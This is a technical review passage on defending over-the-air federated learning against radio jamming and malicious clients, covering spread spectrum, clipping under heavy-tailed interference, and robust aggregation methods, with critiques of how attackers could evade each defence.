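The experiments used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each of ten clients held 6,000 images of only two digits, and together they trained a network with 21,840 parameters. At the server, the interference was about 200 times as strong as one client's signal, a signal-to-interference ratio of −23 decibels. On average, 82% of the clients had channels good enough to transmit in a given round.

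Without spreading, training failed. Pruning alone, with half or a tenth of the coordinates kept, raised accuracy quickly at first, but the interference eventually ruined those models too. Both versions of Spectrum Breathing converged. The adaptive version reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 96.2% in an ideal system without interference or pruning. (The paper's wording reverses these two figures, but it also describes the adaptive version as approaching the ideal case.) The fixed version finished substantially further below the ideal.

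Wang and colleagues attribute the fixed version's gap to approximations in its formula, and the numbers support this. In this setting, the fixed formula gives a factor of 36, while the adaptive formula gives at most about 6 when eight clients transmit. Most of the difference arises because the fixed formula's upper bound on the effect of absent clients is about 5.5 times too high here. Over the 12 million chips plotted, or about 550 rounds, each weight would change about 15 times with a factor of 36 and about 90 times with a factor of 6. The adaptive version may therefore do better mainly because its factor is smaller, not because it follows the gradient.

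Spectrum Breathing also beat COTAF, which raises transmit power relative to the gradient as the gradient shrinks. COTAF avoided divergence but had difficulty reaching high accuracy. In further runs of 7 million chips, both versions of Spectrum Breathing improved as the number of clients rose from 10 to 60 and as the signal-to-interference ratio rose from −25 to 10 decibels.

### Would smaller steps work as well?

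A simpler method might give the same protection. The clients send every coordinate without spreading, and the server divides the received gradient by $G$. The squared error from interference is again $B/G^2$. The error from shrinking the gradient is $(1-1/G)^2A$, which is smaller than the pruning error of $(1-1/G)A$. With $G=8$ and $B=4A$, the total error is $0.83A$, compared with $0.94A$ for Spectrum Breathing.

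Dividing the gradient by 8 has the same effect as making the learning rate eight times smaller. A smaller learning rate would therefore do slightly better than spreading by Wang and colleagues' error measure, with the same airtime and transmit power. None of their six comparison schemes uses a smaller learning rate, so the unprotected model may have failed only because its steps were too large for so much noise.

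Spreading has a clearer advantage in digital systems, where a 9-decibel gain can be enough for a packet to be received. Over-the-air aggregation has no such threshold, and averaging over several small steps reduces noise much as averaging over several chips does.

The pseudo-noise signs help against a jammer that sends the same signal in every round. Without them, the jammer pushes each update in the same direction, and a smaller learning rate shrinks the useful gradient as much as the push. With new random signs in every round, the pushes average to zero. This would also fix the weakness of the reflecting panel on a factory floor where nothing moves. But one random sign per coordinate is enough for this, without pruning or spreading.

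The experiments could not show this benefit because they drew new Gaussian interference for every chip, which averages out with or without random signs. Wang and colleagues call Gaussian interference the worst case, but a persistent signal can harm training more when the signs are not random. Averaging is also less effective against rare extreme bursts, since a burst of 1,000 on one of eight chips still shifts the result by 125.

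### Timing, broadcasts and secrecy

All clients' chips must reach the server in sync. If one client is a chip late, its signs no longer match the server's, and its update turns into noise. In a band 10 megahertz wide, a chip lasts about 100 nanoseconds, in which a radio wave travels 30 metres. An echo that travels 30 metres farther than the direct signal therefore arrives a full chip late. Mobile networks correct for distance by telling each device how early to transmit. Wang and colleagues assume that this correction works perfectly, but they list synchronization errors among the problems that need more study.

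Spectrum Breathing also treats the downlink as free of errors because the server has much more power than the clients, but a jammer close to a client could still disrupt it. The server broadcasts only the latest gradient, not the whole model as in Shi and Sagduyu's experiments, so a client that misses a broadcast stays out of sync even if it receives all the later ones. The server would have to resend the full model from time to time.

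A client cut off from the downlink also misses the new spreading sequences. If it keeps using old ones, despreading turns its outdated update into noise with a fraction of the update's original power. This noise does less harm than the stale models in Shi and Sagduyu's experiments, which pulled the average in a consistent direction.

Finally, the jammer must not know the sequence. In the example with a correct sum of 4, a jammer that multiplies its 10 by the same signs makes the server compute 14, the same result as without spreading. New sequences in every round make old recordings useless, and hearing one chip does not help the jammer predict the next. But the server has to broadcast the sequences, which amount to about one bit per weight per round. Encrypting that broadcast would keep outsiders from reading it. The server could also send a short encrypted seed from which every client generates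 the same sequences.

The clients' own transmissions are harder to hide. In *Secure Over-the-Air Computation Against Multiple Eavesdroppers using Correlated Artificial Noise*, Nordlund, Maßny and colleagues found that the clients' signals reach a lone eavesdropper out of phase, which makes their sum hard to estimate. Several cooperating eavesdroppers can overcome much of this protection. The phase mismatch does not hide the sequence, because all clients flip their signs together, so the sequence has to change faster than a jammer can detect and copy it.

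### Other ways to use the freed bandwidth

Clients that drop part of their updates can also use the spare capacity to avoid the jammer. Suppose the jammer can block only one eighth of the time slots. If the server knows which ones, the clients can leave those slots empty and deliver seven eighths of the update without interference, whereas spreading by a factor of 8 would deliver only one eighth. If the jammer covers every slot, the clients cannot avoid it, but spreading still works.

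Ezawa, Nishimoto and colleagues proposed a defence based on dropout in *Mitigating Jamming Attacks in Over-the-Air Federated Learning via Coordinated Dropout* (2025). Nordlund and colleagues list it among the countermeasures to jamming. Dropout ordinarily means leaving random parts of a neural network out of a training step. Coordination matters over the air, as in Spectrum Breathing, because the channel can only add updates that line up.

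*AirBreath Sensing* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines dropping and spreading for a model that is already trained. Several sensors observe the same object, and each turns its observation into a list of numbers called features. The server uses the over-the-air average of these features to identify the object. Because the model no longer changes, the server can work out in advance which combinations of features best distinguish the classes, and tell all sensors to send only those.

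Dropping information does more harm here than in training, because a later training round can make up for a missing coordinate, while a sensor's missing features directly reduce the accuracy of that classification. The best number of features to send rises with the signal-to-interference ratio and with the number of sensors. On ModelNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects, the method came close to the best setting found by exhaustive search. Like Spectrum Breathing, it models the interference as Gaussian.

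### A malicious client has the code

Every client needs the spreading sequence to take part, so spreading offers no protection against a malicious client. If a malicious client sends a false value with the correct signs, the server recovers that value in full. With a spreading factor of 8, an outsider without the sequence needs eight times as much received power as the malicious client to cause the same squared error in a coordinate. The outsider's errors also vary at random, while the malicious client can push the model in the same direction every time. The server receives only the sum of the clients' values, so it cannot use a median to limit the damage.

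The adaptive version gives a malicious client another way to interfere, because the server averages the gradient statistics that clients report. A client that reports an enormous variance could raise the factor until the clients send only one coordinate per round. The server can detect this, since $D$ times the variance cannot exceed the squared length. But a client could also report an enormous squared length with zero variance, which passes that check and would turn off the spreading by reducing the factor to 1. Clients upload these statistics separately from the over-the-air sum, so the server could take their medians instead of their averages.

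## Clipping the effect of extreme interference

When much of the interference comes in rare, enormous bursts, averaging over chips or over many small training steps removes it only slowly. *Revisiting Analog Over-the-Air Machine Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites theory and measurements indicating that interference of this kind is common on real radio channels. A server can reduce the damage by clipping, which replaces any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself. This works well against random bursts, but a jammer can choose a signal that clipping lets through.

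### Interference with infinite variance

Yang and colleagues model the interference $\xi$ in each entry of the received gradient with a symmetric alpha-stable distribution. Its density usually has no explicit formula, so they define it by its characteristic function:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{j\omega\xi}\right]=\exp\left(-\delta^{\alpha}|\omega|^{\alpha}\right)$$

The scale $\delta$ sets the typical size of the interference, and the tail index $\alpha$, which is at most 2, controls how often extreme values occur. The distribution is Gaussian at $\alpha=2$ and Cauchy at $\alpha=1$, where the tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Yang and colleagues study values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, for which the mean is zero and the variance is infinite.

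The variance is infinite because large bursts are too common. For large $\lambda$, the chance that the interference exceeds $\lambda$ falls in proportion to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, bursts ten times as large are about 32 times rarer, but each adds 100 times as much to the average square. Each tenfold range of burst sizes therefore adds about three times as much to the variance as the range below it, and the total grows without limit. The same happens for any $\alpha$ below 2, since $10^\alpha$ is then less than 100.

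The average of $n$ independent alpha-stable values is also alpha-stable, with its scale multiplied by $n^{1/\alpha-1}$. This factor is $1/\sqrt n$ for Gaussian noise, but heavier tails make averaging much less useful. They also reduce the processing gain of spread spectrum. The last column of the table comes from the convergence result described below.

| Tail index | How much rarer a burst ten times as large is | Noise reduction from averaging 100 values | Increase in rounds needed to halve the error bound |
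|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | far beyond any fixed factor | 10 times | 2 times |
| 1.9 | 79 times | 8.9 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 4.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 1.5 times | 1,024 times |

In a large model, at least one weight is almost certain to receive an extreme burst of interference, because there are so many weights. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million. With $\alpha=1.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, half of the entries receive interference smaller than about 0.1, but the largest burst in a typical round is about 2,700. At a learning rate of 0.03, that burst moves one weight by about 80.

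### Training without clipping

Yang and colleagues proved that over-the-air gradient descent can still reach the best model, without any clipping, if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the round number. The expected error, measured as the sum over the weights of each weight's error raised to the power $\alpha$, then falls at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{k^{\alpha-1}}.$$

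Momentum, which adds a fraction of earlier updates to the current one, changes only the constant in front of this rate. More clients reduce the effect of fading channels, but the exponent still depends only on the interference. In simulations with 100 clients and images of handwritten digits, training was slower with smaller $\alpha$, consistent with the theorem.

The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks. Its proof also assumes that the average of $|\xi|^\alpha$ is finite, but for alpha-stable interference with $\alpha$ below 2, the average of $|\xi|^p$ is finite only for $p$ smaller than $\alpha$. Replacing $\alpha$ with a slightly smaller number fixes this but gives a slightly slower rate. The interference must also average to zero and be independent of the training, which is a more serious restriction for jamming.

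### Can interference improve a model?

The paper's subtitle, *The Blessing and Curse of Interference*, refers to a second result, about generalisation, or how well a model handles new data. Yang and colleagues bound the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data. With probability at least $1-p$, the gap is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\log(\lambda^2|D|)+\log(1/p)}{|D|}},$$

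where $|D|$ is the number of training examples, $B$ the largest possible loss on one example and $\lambda$ here a limit on how fast the loss's gradient changes. The bound gets smaller as $\alpha$ does. The proof treats training as a continuous random path and uses $\alpha$ to limit the path's fractal dimension, a measure of how thoroughly it fills space.

The possible benefit is small. With 60,000 examples, $\lambda=1$ and $p=0.05$, lowering $\alpha$ from 1.9 to 1.1 reduces the upper bound from about 2.7% of $B$ to 2.1%, and the gap itself may not shrink. A small gap also does not make a model accurate, since a model that guesses at random does equally badly on old and new data.

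In the experiments, heavier-tailed interference led to higher test accuracy on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. However, Yang and colleagues did not average these results over repeated runs, so chance may explain some of the difference. They suggest that a burst sometimes moves the model out of a poor local minimum, but add that this "only occurs fortuitously", because the interference does not depend on the state of training. A jammer can adapt its signal to the state of training, but has no reason to send a burst when it would help the model.

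### Median Anchored Clipping

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning Over the Air*, clip each entry of the received gradient around the median of all the entries. The server receives $g=(g_1,\dots,g_d)$, one number per weight, already averaged over the clients and distorted by the channel. It then does the following:

1. It finds the median $m$ of the $d$ entries.
2. It subtracts $m$ from every entry.
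3. It limits each result to the range from $-C$ to $C$.
4. It adds $m$ back and uses the result to update the model.

The first three steps and the addition amount to

$$\check g_i=m+\operatorname{sign}(g_i-m)\,\min(|g_i-m|,\,C).$$

Suppose a model has five weights and a burst adds 50 to the third entry. The table compares Median Anchored Clipping with norm clipping, the usual alternative, which shrinks the whole vector to a maximum length. Both methods use a limit of 0.5.

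| | Entries |
|---|---|
| Correct average | 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 |
| Received | 0.2, −0.1, 50.3, 0.1, −0.2 |
| Norm clipping | 0.002, −0.001, 0.5, 0.001, −0.002 |
| Median Anchored Clipping | 0.2, −0.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.2 |

Norm clipping limits the update's length, but the interference burst makes up almost all of what remains. Median Anchored Clipping reduces the error in the third entry from 50 to 0.3 and does not change the other entries.

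Li and colleagues' convergence theorem does not require a convex loss. If $\eta\le 2/L$ and $C>\sqrt2\,G$, the average squared length of the gradient over $K$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{2\,(f(w_0)-f(w^*))}{K\,p_C\,(2-\eta L)\,\eta}+\frac{\eta^2 dL}{2}\left(p_C\left(\tfrac{C}{\sqrt2}-G\right)^2+(1-p_C)\,C^2\right).$$

Here $f(w_0)-f(w^*)$ is how far the starting loss is above its minimum, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is a limit on how fast the gradient changes and $G$ is the greatest length of any client's gradient. The probability $p_C$ that the interference in an entry is at most $C/\sqrt2-G$ is roughly $1-(\delta/C)^\alpha$. The first term vanishes as training continues. The second remains, but a smaller learning rate reduces it.

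The bound's second term is proportional to $\eta^2$, so it shrinks too fast as the learning rate $\eta$ falls. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ keeps the average squared gradient near $\eta L\sigma^2/2$ per weight, which is proportional to $\eta$. The bound is also very loose for large models. For ResNet-18 with $G=L=1$ and the main experiments' learning rate and interference, the second term exceeds 1,000 for every permitted threshold, although the squared gradient can never exceed 1. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

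### Results against random bursts

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and a small network on handwritten characters. They used 50 clients, a learning rate of 0.03, $\alpha=1.5$ and $\delta=0.1$. Without clipping, accuracy fluctuated widely and peaked well below the accuracy reached over an ideal channel. Norm clipping helped little, even with a tuned threshold, while Median Anchored Clipping made training much steadier and more accurate. The paper plots these accuracies but does not list them.

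In further tests on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, training stayed stable when $\alpha$ fell to 1.1, and different thresholds gave similar results. Training also stayed stable as $\delta$ rose from 0.05 to 0.3, which lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio from −35 to −50 decibels, where the noise has 100,000 times the power of the gradient.

The −50 decibel figure overstates the noise that most weights received. When $\alpha$ is 1.5, the total noise power in a round is on average about four times that of the largest single burst, so a few entries contain most of it. If the same power were spread evenly over ResNet-18's entries at $\delta=0.1$, each would receive noise of about 1.6 instead of the typical 0.1. The figure is therefore not comparable with the −23 decibels of Gaussian interference in the Spectrum Breathing experiments.

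The experiments show the advantage of clipping entries separately, but they also do not show whether centring them on the median helps. In a large layer, positive and negative gradient entries often roughly balance, so the median is near zero. Median Anchored Clipping is then almost the same as limiting each entry to the range from $-C$ to $C$, a standard method that Li and colleagues did not test.

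### A median of entries, not of clients

Median Anchored Clipping uses a median across weights as a reference point for clipping, whereas the coordinate-wise median described earlier combines the clients' values for each weight. Suppose three clients send 1, 2 and −30 for the same weight. The median over clients is 1, but an over-the-air server receives only their average, −9. If the median of the averages for the other weights is 0 and $C$ is 10, Median Anchored Clipping leaves the −9 unchanged.

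A smaller threshold would limit the error, but the server could not determine whether a malicious client, a burst or an unusual honest gradient had caused it. Clipping can therefore also shrink an honest update when a weight needs a large change.

### A jammer that stays below the threshold

Clipping does not stop the steady push described in the previous section if the push stays below the limit. Suppose the gradient of a single weight equals the weight minus its best value, and a jammer adds 0.4 to the received gradient in every round. Clipping the received gradient to between −0.5 and 0.5 does not remove this distortion as the true gradient approaches −0.4, so the weight converges to 0.4 below its best value. Li and colleagues' guarantee does not apply because their proof assumes that the interference is symmetric around zero.

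Many small distortions can also add up to a large one. If a jammer adds $b$ to each of $d$ entries, the added vector has length $b\sqrt d$, and for ResNet-18, $\sqrt d$ is about 3,300. The theorem requires $C$ to be greater than the length of any client's whole gradient, so a distortion within the limit in every entry can be thousands of times as long as the true gradient.

The jammer must be powerful to do this, because the server divides what it receives by the number of clients. If there are 50 clients and the average gradient is 0.3 times as long as one client's gradient, the jammer's signal must arrive with (50 × 0.3)² = 225 times the power of one client's signal to produce a distortion as long as the average. The jammer in the R-SFLLM simulations transmitted at 316 times a client's power.

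A jammer can also weaken Median Anchored Clipping by moving the median itself. If the jammer adds 10 to every entry in the five-weight example, the server receives 10.2, 9.9, 10.3, 10.1 and 9.8. The median is 10.1 and no entry is more than 0.3 away from it, so the server clips nothing. Every entry keeps its error of 10, and the server would also clip nothing if the jammer added a million. Clipping around zero would have limited every error to 0.7 or less. A jammer can do this without knowing the gradient, as long as it sends a steady signal that reaches more than half of the entries with the same sign and strength.

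Clipping around zero fixes this weakness, but it is still ineffective against strong noise in every entry. If Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 50 and the limit is 0.5, nearly every entry ends up at the limit. On average, about 0.8% of a small gradient remains, with noise of about 0.5. Using a learning rate 125 times smaller without clipping would also keep 0.8% of the gradient, with noise of 0.4. Clipping has an advantage when the jammer concentrates its power in a few entries, so a jammer that knows about the defence would spread that power out.

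The secret random signs from the previous section can stop a steady push from accumulating, provided the server clips around zero. If the server used the median instead, a strong jammer's signal would split the entries into a positive and a negative group, and the median would fall in the larger one. The server could also look for jamming directly. Nordlund and colleagues cite a method that uses dummy samples to detect active attacks. In a simple version, all clients would send zero in a few secret positions, so anything the server received there would be interference. With $\alpha=1.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the median of 100 such positions would have a standard error of only about 0.02, so a constant push of 0.4 would be easy to detect.

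### Later work on random and adaptive interference

Research since 2024 has mostly aimed for faster convergence under random noise. *Adaptive Federated Learning Over the Air* (2025), for example, presents an Adam-like method that adjusts the step size for each weight and converges at a rate of $1/T$ over $T$ rounds.

*Federated learning with heavy-tailed gradient noise and communication noise* (Zhao and Liu, 2026) allows for noise on both the uplink and the downlink. The server keeps a running average of the gradients it receives and clips or normalises this average before updating the model. Zhao and Liu prove convergence for non-convex losses and test the method on logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. Their proof assumes that the noise averages to zero given everything that has happened so far, so it does not cover interference that persistently pushes the gradients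 in one direction.

Clipping after averaging may also help a jammer that sends occasional bursts. Suppose the running average gives the newest gradient a weight of 0.1, and a burst adds 1,000 to one entry of that gradient. The same entry of the average rises by 100, and this excess then shrinks by 10% each round. With a clipping limit of 0.5 per entry, the burst alone keeps that entry at the limit for about 50 rounds. Median Anchored Clipping would confine the burst's direct effect to one round.

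None of these studies tests clipping of an over-the-air sum against a jammer that adapts to it. The nearest evidence comes from malicious clients. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, attacked centred clipping, in which the server limits how far each client's update can be from the previous round's result. The server broadcasts that result, and the attackers used it to choose small distortions that the server would accept and that added up over many rounds. This lowered image-classification test accuracy by up to 33%. The figure does not apply to a jammer, because the attackers knew the honest clients' data and sent separate updates, but the experiment confirms that small, consistent distortions can defeat clipping.

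An attacker may be able to design such a signal without knowing the exact radio channel. *ROME* (2025) trained a neural network to generate jamming signals within a chosen power limit, without knowing the exact jamming channel or the particular signal under attack. However, the target was a trained system for sending images, and disrupting one image is easier than steering a model over hundreds of training rounds.

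Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, combine clipping with defences against malicious clients. They found that existing defences perform poorly when honest gradients have heavy-tailed noise, since an honest update can then look as extreme as a malicious one. The noise they studied comes from the training data, not the channel, so their results do not establish how clipping would perform against a jammer.

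## Robust aggregation when updates add up in the air

Clipping can shrink an extreme sum, but it can't remove a malicious client's contribution from it. A median or Krum could, but both need each client's update separately, and collecting the updates one by one would give up the airtime that over-the-air aggregation saves. Researchers have therefore looked for defences that need only one or a few sums per round.

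### A median computed from sums

A single sum is not enough to compute the geometric median, but a method Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937 approximates it by repeatedly taking weighted averages. Pillutla and colleagues used this method with encrypted sums. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies it to sums formed in the radio channel.

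Each client pulls the estimate $z$ towards its own model $w_k$ with a fixed strength $\alpha_k$, however far away it is. At the median, these pulls cancel:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,\frac{w_k-z}{\lVert w_k-z\rVert}=0$$

Treating the distances as known numbers and solving for $z$ gives Weiszfeld's iteration:

$$z_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_k\beta_k w_k}{\sum_k\beta_k},\qquad \beta_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\max(\nu,\lVert z-w_k\rVert)}$$

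The small constant $\nu$, 0.0001 in the experiments, prevents division by zero. The weight $\beta_k$ depends only on the client's own model and on $z$, so each client can calculate it without knowing anything about the others. One iteration then works as follows:

1. The server broadcasts its current estimate $z$, starting with the shared model from the previous round.
2. Each client measures how far its model is from $z$ and calculates $\beta_k$.
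3. All clients transmit $\beta_k w_k$, followed by the single number $\beta_k$, at the same time.
4. The server divides the first sum by the second to get the new estimate.

In the earlier example, four honest clients send 1, 3, 4 and 7, and a malicious one sends 100. The estimate starts at the plain mean of 23, then moves through 9.6, 6.0, 5.6, 5.0, 4.6 and 4.3, approaching the median of 4.

Each iteration takes one broadcast and one joint transmission one number longer than the model. With 50 clients, the method saves uplink time only if it finishes in fewer than 50 iterations. Huang and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 per training round and do not report how many they needed. Pillutla and colleagues used about three. In the example, three iterations give 5.6, which is much better than 23 but still above 4. Starting from the previous round's model should help, because it is usually close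 to the honest updates.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with 50 clients that held equal random shares of the MNIST digits and trained a simple linear classifier. In one attack, malicious clients relabelled every digit $i$ as $9-i$. In the other, they sent models designed to reverse the sign of the average. (The printed formula for this attack divides by the number of honest clients instead of malicious ones, which makes it weaker than intended against a plain mean. The length of an outlier hardly affects a geometric median, so the mistake matters little here.) Training withstood both attacks, and accuracy was only slightly lower over the radio channel than with an error-free calculation of the same median. The gap grew with the number of malicious clients.

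The method also lets a jammer distort the server's whole estimate by corrupting only the sum of the weights, which is sent as one number alongside the classifier's 7,850. If that sum should be 2 and interference raises it to 4, the server halves every number in its estimate. Repeating the sum at several secret positions would take almost no airtime and would let the server use the median of the copies.

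### When a client misreports its weight

The server never sees an individual weight, so it can't check whether a client calculated its own correctly. Suppose the current estimate in the example is 5. The honest clients' weighted values then sum to 9.25 and their weights to 2.25. If the malicious client sends 100 with its correct weight of 1/95, the next estimate is 4.6. If it claims a weight of 1 instead, the estimate is 33.6. The client can also send a weighted value that doesn't match its weight. A weighted value of 103.25 with a weight of zero makes the estimate exactly 50.

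The client has to estimate the other clients' sums to hit a chosen number, but it can do damage without knowing them. Repeating the iteration doesn't help, since the client can lie each time. Huang and colleagues' experiments don't cover this, because the attackers in them corrupt their models and then weight them honestly. The method, like Pillutla and colleagues' version, therefore protects against poisoned data and faulty training, but not against a client that cheats during aggregation.

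### Outweighing an attacker with full power

A client that sends false updates still can't transmit above its radio's maximum power. *BEV-SGD* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) bases a defence on this limit. The name combines best-effort voting (BEV) with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method.

In ordinary over-the-air aggregation, clients with good channels reduce their power so that every signal arrives as strongly as the weakest. Malicious clients have no reason to reduce theirs. Fan and colleagues' formulas imply that, if all clients have equal transmitters and randomly fading channels, a malicious client's full-power signal arrives with 2.8 times the amplitude of an honest client's when there are ten clients, and 8.9 times when there are 100. Best-effort voting removes this advantage by having honest clients transmit at full power too.

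The attack Fan and colleagues consider is to send a gradient with its sign reversed. With a small enough learning rate, training still moves in the right direction if

$$\sum_{\text{honest}}\sqrt{P_i}\,\sigma_i\;>\;\sum_{\text{malicious}}\sqrt{P_n}\,\sigma_n,$$

where $P$ is a client's maximum power and $\sigma$ the typical strength of its channel. The square root appears because radio signals add by amplitude, and power is amplitude squared.

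If all clients have equal power and similar channels, the honest ones win whenever they are in the majority. Under the usual power control, the limit for $U$ clients is $U/(1+\sqrt{\pi U}/2)$, which allows two malicious clients out of ten or ten out of 100. (Fan and colleagues print a stricter limit, without the division by 2, but it doesn't follow from their own condition.)

A single malicious client can still outweigh the honest ones if its signal is strong enough. Against nine honest clients, it needs more than nine times their amplitude, or more than 81 times their power. In open space, it could get the same advantage by being at one-ninth of their distance from the server. A malicious client as powerful as the jammer in the R-SFLLM simulations would have the weight of almost 18 honest ones.

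The attack slows training even when the summed gradient still points in the right direction. If four of ten clients are malicious, their reversed gradients cancel four of the six honest ones, leaving about a fifth of the normal gradient. At the same learning rate, training would take roughly five times as many rounds.

Fan and colleagues' proof that reversing the gradient is the strongest possible attack overlooks a stronger one. In their model, an honest client computes its gradient from one random example, so much of its transmit power carries sampling noise. A malicious client can average over all of its examples and use its power to send the reversed true gradient. If the noise in an honest gradient is three times as large as the true gradient, the malicious client's push is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as strong as an honest client's, so three malicious clients would outweigh seven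 honest ones.

The experiments trained a network with 50,890 weights to recognise handwritten digits, using ten clients. When one malicious client had the best channel, training with the usual power control failed, while best-effort voting still converged. The usual power control withstood up to three randomly chosen attackers but not four. Best-effort voting withstood four, though it learned more slowly. Without an attack, best-effort voting lost about 2% in performance.

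All clients in these tests held data from the same distribution. Fan and colleagues left non-IID data to later work. With such data, transmitting at full power would give a client near the server permanently more influence on the model. They also assume that malicious clients truthfully report the mean and variance of their gradients, which the server uses to scale the sum. Taking medians of these statistics would help, as it would in Spectrum Breathing.

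*One-Bit Byzantine-Tolerant Distributed Learning via Over-the-Air Computation*, a 2023 paper, has each client send only the sign of each gradient entry, and the server follows the majority. A malicious client then can't send an extreme value, but it may still be able to transmit its votes at higher power than the other clients.

### Random groups in separate time slots

The server can compare sums over several small groups of clients instead of taking one sum over all of them. In *Robust Federated Learning via Over-The-Air Computation*, Sifaou and Li (2021) divide the clients into new random groups of equal size in every round. Each group transmits in its own time slot, and the channel adds the updates within the group. The server divides each sum by the number of clients in the group and takes the geometric median of these averages.

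One malicious client can ruin its own group's average but not the averages of other groups. With $B$ malicious clients and $G$ groups, at most $B$ groups are contaminated, so the median's guarantee holds if $B<G/2$. Larger groups save time slots but let each malicious client spoil more honest updates. The table shows the effect for 20 clients, 4 of them malicious.

| Groups | Clients per group | Contaminated groups, on average | Rounds in which at least half are contaminated |
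|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.7 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 3.1 | 86% |
| 4 | 5 | 2.9 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.9 | 100% |

If 16 of 20 clients are honest and send 5, and the four malicious ones send −1,000, then splitting them into ten groups of two leaves at least six groups with an average of 5, so the median of the group averages is also 5. With five groups of four, three groups typically contain malicious clients. If one has two malicious clients and the other two have one each, the group averages are about −498, −246, −246, 5 and 5. The median is then about −246, even though 80% of the clients are honest.

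Grouping saves the most airtime when malicious clients are few in absolute terms. The server needs at least nine groups to tolerate four malicious clients, however many honest clients there are. Ten groups cut airtime to a half with 20 clients and to a tenth with 100. The server has to assume in advance an upper limit on $B$, the number of malicious clients, and if that limit is too low, the median can fail without warning.

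Contamination also weakens the median before it fails. In Sifaou and Li's convergence bound, the squared error left after training is proportional to $C^2$, with

$$C=\frac{2-2q}{1-2q},\qquad q=\frac{B}{G}.$$

Putting the 20 clients into pairs raises $q$ from 0.2 to 0.4 and $C^2$ from 7.1 to 36. The actual harm from pairing is probably smaller, because averaging two honest clients' updates roughly halves the variance, and the bound leaves out most of this benefit. The bound also requires a strongly convex loss function, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

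The 2021 experiment had 100 clients in 20 groups. Nine clients, the most that 20 groups allow, were malicious and sent random vectors with a large variance. The model failed to learn the handwritten digits with plain over-the-air averaging but learned them quickly with the grouped version. In a longer paper, *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2022), Sifaou and Li got similar results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. However, random vectors are among the easier attacks to resist because they don't push the model in a consistent direction.

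### How an attacker could defeat the groups

The condition $B<G/2$ assumes that malicious clients transmit only in their own slots. Sifaou and Li give no way to enforce this, and an analog signal carries no signature that the server could check. A single malicious client that transmits in all ten slots contaminates all ten groups. Giving each group a secret spreading code would reduce the client's interference with other groups to weaker noise, since it knows only its own group's code, but would bring back the drawbacks of spreading.

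A jammer can also help malicious clients that keep to the schedule. In the example with ten pairs, the four malicious clients land in four different groups in 69% of rounds. Strong interference in one clean slot then raises the number of spoiled groups to five, and the median loses its guarantee. Interference in two clean slots is enough in 99% of rounds. If each of the 20 clients had its own slot, the jammer would have to spoil six. The malicious clients know their own slots, so they can tell the jammer which ones to avoid.

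### Mixing group averages for non-IID data

A geometric median can fail even without an attacker if the honest updates differ too much. Suppose three groups send 0 and two send 10 because their clients hold different data. The average is 4, but the median is 0, so the two groups that sent 10 have no effect on the result.

Sifaou and Li reduce this problem by resampling. The server forms new vectors, each the average of $s$ randomly chosen group averages, and uses every group average $s$ times in all. It then takes the geometric median of the new vectors. With $s=2$ in this example, the server might get 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose median is 5. Resampling takes no airtime because the server already has the sums it needs. *ByzFL*, a 2025 research framework for robust federated learning, includes related methods under the name pre-aggregation.

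The table shows Sifaou and Li's accuracy with a small neural network on handwritten digits after 500 rounds with 20 groups.

| Malicious clients | Non-IID, no resampling | Non-IID, s = 2 | Non-IID, s = 3 | IID, no resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 90.3% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 92.6% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 92.8% | 95.5% | 95.3% |

Resampling clearly helps, but the figures are weak evidence of resistance to attack. On non-IID data, accuracy is higher with five malicious clients than with none, so the attack can't have been very harmful. Sifaou and Li do not name the attack beside these results. The only one they specify for non-IID data has malicious clients copy an honest client's update, which gives that client too much influence but adds no false information.

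The non-IID test set also made some digits much more common than others. In one experiment, each digit had 60% as many examples as the previous digit, so zeros and ones made up about 64% of the total. If the same setting applied here, a model could reach nearly the accuracy in the second column by recognising only those two digits. That would fit with a median that ignores groups holding rare data.

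Resampling also spreads contamination, because each bad group average can enter up to $s$ of the new vectors. This tightens the condition to $B<G/(2s)$. With 20 groups, the guarantee covers up to nine malicious clients without resampling, four with $s=2$ and three with $s=3$, so it does not cover the results for five malicious clients. In the example with 4 malicious clients out of 20, the server would need at least 17 groups for $s=2$, which removes almost all of the saving from over-the-air aggregation.

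### Keeping suspected attackers together

Random assignment wastes many honest updates because it spreads malicious clients over many groups. If 40 clients, 6 of them malicious, are split into five groups of eight, on average only about 1.2 groups have no malicious clients, and these contain about 9 of the 34 honest clients. If the server knew which clients were malicious and put them all in one group, the other four groups would contain 32 honest clients and no malicious ones.

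FedSAC (federated learning with secure adaptive clustering) tries to come close to this arrangement. *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the median with a comparison like FLTrust's, applied to groups instead of single clients. The server discards any group whose average differs too much in direction from the server's own clean gradient, so even two groups can be enough.

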